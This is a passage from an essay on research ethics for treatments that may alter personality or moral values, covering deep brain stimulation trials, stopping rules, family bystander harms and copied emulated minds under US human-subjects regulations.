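Psychedelics would be a natural candidate for such an extension. The philosopher Andrew Peterson wrote for a 2023 workshop by the US health department (HHS) that these drugs can cause "substantive and irreversible changes" to people's beliefs and sense of self. The evidence that the changes are irreversible is weak, but a legislature that requires special review for an electrode should have a reason not to require it for a drug with similar effects on values.

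### Are some changes off limits?

A stricter view is that researchers should not risk certain changes even if the participant agrees to them. The clearest candidate is the loss of moral concern.

US regulations set no such limit on risk for subjects who consent, according to the ethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch. She was speaking at a workshop held by the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal office that oversees the Common Rule. Its *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) summarises the workshop. Another speaker, Seema Shah, cited the Nuremberg Code, which says that the risk should never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.

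There are two arguments for limiting the risks to conscience that volunteers may accept. First, people can consent to risks to themselves, but when a man stops caring whether he hurts others, much of the harm falls on people who did not consent. Second, someone who has lost his moral concern has also lost a main reason to want it back. John Stuart Mill argued that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that was meant to justify it. Similarly, a volunteer who agrees to risk his conscience is using his moral judgement to put that judgement at risk.

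Taken literally, the limit would forbid too much. Removing a tumour from the frontal lobe may damage a patient's empathy, but a patient who would otherwise die can reasonably accept that. Some people with OCD are tormented by fear that they have sinned or harmed someone. Treatment works partly by making them worry less about right and wrong, so a committee that protected every degree of moral concern would have to forbid it.

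The limit is more plausible if it covers only severe losses, such as indifference to other people's suffering, and only studies with a substantial risk of them. It would then rarely affect treatments for serious illness and would mainly apply to healthy volunteers and people with mild conditions, who have little to gain that could justify such a loss.

### What a committee could require

The three views would lead a committee to use many of the same safeguards, but with different degrees of strictness. The table gives examples.

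| Safeguard | Ordinary review | Special review | Some changes off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits to protect | Researchers and participants choose them before the trial | A specialist body approves the list | The list always includes concern for others |
| Stopping threshold | Pause if losses clearly exceed those in the control group | The specialist body decides whether to resume | Stop after one confirmed severe loss |
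| Monitor who knew the participant | A friend or relative answers questions | An outside clinician also interviews the friend | The monitor can request a pause even if the participant is content |
| Increasing strength | The team checks one group before starting the next | Each increase needs permission | The team stays well below any strength likely to cause a severe loss |
| Follow-up | The sponsor pays for at least a year, and longer for implants | The specialist body receives reports for 5 to 10 years | Reports also cover harm to other people |

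It is hard to set a stopping threshold that avoids false alarms and still detects real losses. Suppose 20 participants complete a questionnaire on concern for others that has a test-retest reliability of 0.8. Even if nobody has changed, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a "reliable" loss through measurement error. A team that stopped at the first loss would end many harmless trials. Waiting for three losses would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 1 per cent. But if 4 of the 20 had really lost a standard deviation of concern, the team would have about a 25 per cent chance of seeing three losses.

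A two-step rule would work better. The team would interview the participant and someone who knows her after any apparent loss, and would pause the trial after a smaller number of confirmed losses.

The committee should make this rule a condition of approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a committee can suspend a study that does not follow the committee's requirements or that is associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. A loss of concern may count as neither unexpected nor serious, but the committee can still suspend the study if the team ignores a required threshold.

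The monitor poses a different problem, because people who knew the participant well, such as Martin's sister, are seldom independent. The team could divide the job between her and a clinician with no stake in the trial. She would describe what Martin does, and the clinician would compare her account with one she gave before treatment. Federal rules already allow a committee to have a third party observe the research, which gives it some authority to appoint the clinician. Martin should choose which friend or relative takes part, since that person will be discussing his private life.

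Raising the strength of a treatment in stages protects people mainly against common harms. Suppose a team treats three people at the lowest strength, six at the next and twelve at the highest. If a harm affects one person in ten at every strength, the chance that it occurs at least once is 27 per cent in the first group, 47 per cent in the second and 72 per cent in the third. If the team relies on a questionnaire that detects only 35 per cent of cases, its chance of noticing the harm is about 35 per cent even in the third group. The team must also wait long enough between stages. If people's priorities shift over six months, a check after two weeks will detect little of the change.

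There is hardly any direct evidence that these safeguards protect personality. No trial seems to have compared participants with and without them. Merner's study of Parkinson's patients at least shows that participants can choose in advance which traits to protect.

Stopping rules have halted at least one DBS trial, though not because of personality changes. In 2017 Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues reported that the sponsor of a depression trial had stopped it, with 90 patients enrolled, after an interim analysis suggested it would not show a benefit. But about half the patients had responded after two years of stimulation, though expectation may explain part of this because by then they knew the stimulation was real. If benefits can take two years to appear, harms to personality might too, which is a good reason to fund long follow-up.

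### When the harm falls on the family

Committees have to treat harm from the later use of a trial's findings differently from harm that a participant causes during the trial. For example, a DBS trial might reveal a setting that makes people less sympathetic, and an army might later use it on soldiers. In the same trial, a participant on that setting might empty the bank account he shares with his wife.

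Section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule requires a committee weighing risks and benefits to leave aside "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The FDA's rule for ethics committees, as reproduced on FindLaw, contains the same instruction. The army's use of the setting is an application of knowledge, so the committee should not count it. The wife's loss results from the trial itself and would have occurred even if the researchers had learned nothing.

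At the OHRP workshop, the ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman defined bystander risk as the prospect of harm to identifiable people, other than the subjects, that results directly from research activities and not from the knowledge they produce. Shah reported that some people nevertheless read the instruction on long-range effects as excluding all risks to third parties, while others think it only separates ethics review from policy analysis. The second reading fits the wording better. However, the rule only requires the committee to weigh risks to subjects, so it may ask about the wife but doesn't have to. The main exception in the federal rules is for fetuses.

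DBS can affect patients' families as well as patients. Most couples in the Paris study had marital conflict after surgery, and the Dutch patient ran up serious debts. But not every upset in a family should count against a trial. A wife may be unhappy because her husband can walk again and no longer does as she says. A committee could count lost savings, violence and neglected children as harms, and treat a spouse's disappointment as a reason to offer the couple support. It should also count benefits to the family, such as the several free hours a day a wife may gain if her husband can dress and feed himself again.

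Nobody has settled how much risk to bystanders is acceptable. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health asked a group of experts about a proposal to infect volunteers with the Zika virus. The group recommended against proceeding then, partly because researchers could not reduce the risk to other people to nearly zero. Fernandez Lynch pointed out that this standard gives bystanders more protection than research subjects enrolled without consent receive, since those subjects may be exposed to minimal risk. She thought minimal risk was the right limit for bystanders if research is a special activity. Otherwise, she suggested using the test from negligence law, which allows people to impose reasonable risks on others.

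Fernandez Lynch was discussing physical harm to people who cannot be asked or warned, but a DBS team can usually speak to the patient's wife. Should she be able to stop him from joining? Fernandez Lynch called this one of the most challenging situations. A veto seems too strong when the patient is severely ill, because his wife could keep him from a treatment he needs. With his permission, the team could instead tell her which changes to watch for, give her a number to call, and help the couple agree on spending limits before the operation.

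Trials of possible cures for HIV give some idea of how well such precautions work. Participants stop taking the drugs that keep them from infecting others, so that researchers can see whether the cure has worked. According to the research physician Donn Colby, one centre in Thailand screens out people who are likely to take sexual risks, counsels participants at every visit, and offers their partners counselling and referral for preventive drugs. Known infections of partners are rare, but Colby described two cases in which participants infected regular partners whom the researchers had already counselled. Warnings may work even less well in a DBS trial if the stimulation impairs the participant's judgement.

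A relative can also become a research subject. David Lounsbury, who studies health behaviour, suggested that people should count as subjects if researchers collect private information about them and can identify them. If a team asks Martin's sister how his change has affected *her* life, it needs her consent or a valid waiver, and the committee must consider the risks of the research to her. A DBS team could enrol one close relative of each participant from the start, but this would not protect the participant's children or employees.

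### Altered values in minds that could be copied

Writers on emulation worry about much larger groups of bystanders. Hanson and Shulman both discuss organisations staffed by many copies of the same worker. Such copies could cooperate unusually well, because each would know the others wanted the same things. If an edit had weakened their concern for outsiders, they would all share that fault.

Suppose an edit has a 1 per cent chance of making someone indifferent to other people's suffering. If 10,000 different people have the edit and their reactions are independent, about 100 of them will become indifferent, and the rest can notice and resist them. If instead one person has the edit and an employer makes 10,000 copies of her, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will be indifferent and a 1 per cent chance that all will be. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but in the second case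 there may be no unaffected colleague to object. This matters most if the copies run a bank, a police force or a government.

Even a single altered mind can be dangerous if it has power. If Ana's edit makes her care less about fairness, her friends may suffer a little, but if she is a judge, everyone who appears before her may suffer, and they will probably never know that she took part in a study.

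The instruction on long-range effects would exclude some of these effects. If a company reads the results of Ana's trial and edits its own workers, it is applying knowledge gained in the research. But if Ana returns to the bench with altered values, the people she judges face a direct consequence of the trial. A company that hires the edited Ana and copies her falls between these cases, because the study produced her values but the company decided to copy her. Shah mentioned the legal idea of an "intervening cause", an action by someone else that comes between the first person's act and the harm. The company's decision might therefore relieve the researchers of some responsibility, but not all of it if they could easily have foreseen that a company would want to copy her.

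At the workshop, the philosopher Daniel Hausman gave several reasons not to make ethics committees the protectors of third parties. The committees already have too much to do, and different committees would reach different decisions. How to distribute the risks and benefits of science across society is also a question for political philosophy. But the committees already exist, and Hausman could see no obvious alternative. The bioethicist David Resnik thought committees should consider only identifiable third parties, because considering anyone else starts to resemble making public policy.

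On Resnik's test, a committee could consider Ana's friends and colleagues but not everyone her copies might one day govern. It could still help protect those people by setting conditions on the study, such as forbidding anyone to copy the edited Ana for work until the follow-up was complete, or excluding volunteers who hold public office. These conditions would bind the research team, but an ethics committee has no power over a company that hires Ana after the study ends.

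Legislatures should therefore decide whether edited minds may be copied by the thousand, or hold office at all. They could require employers to disclose edits, limit the number of copies with the same edit in one institution, or set up a regulator to test the copies' values before they take up their posts. An ethics committee could reasonably ask to see such a law before approving the first edit to a judge.
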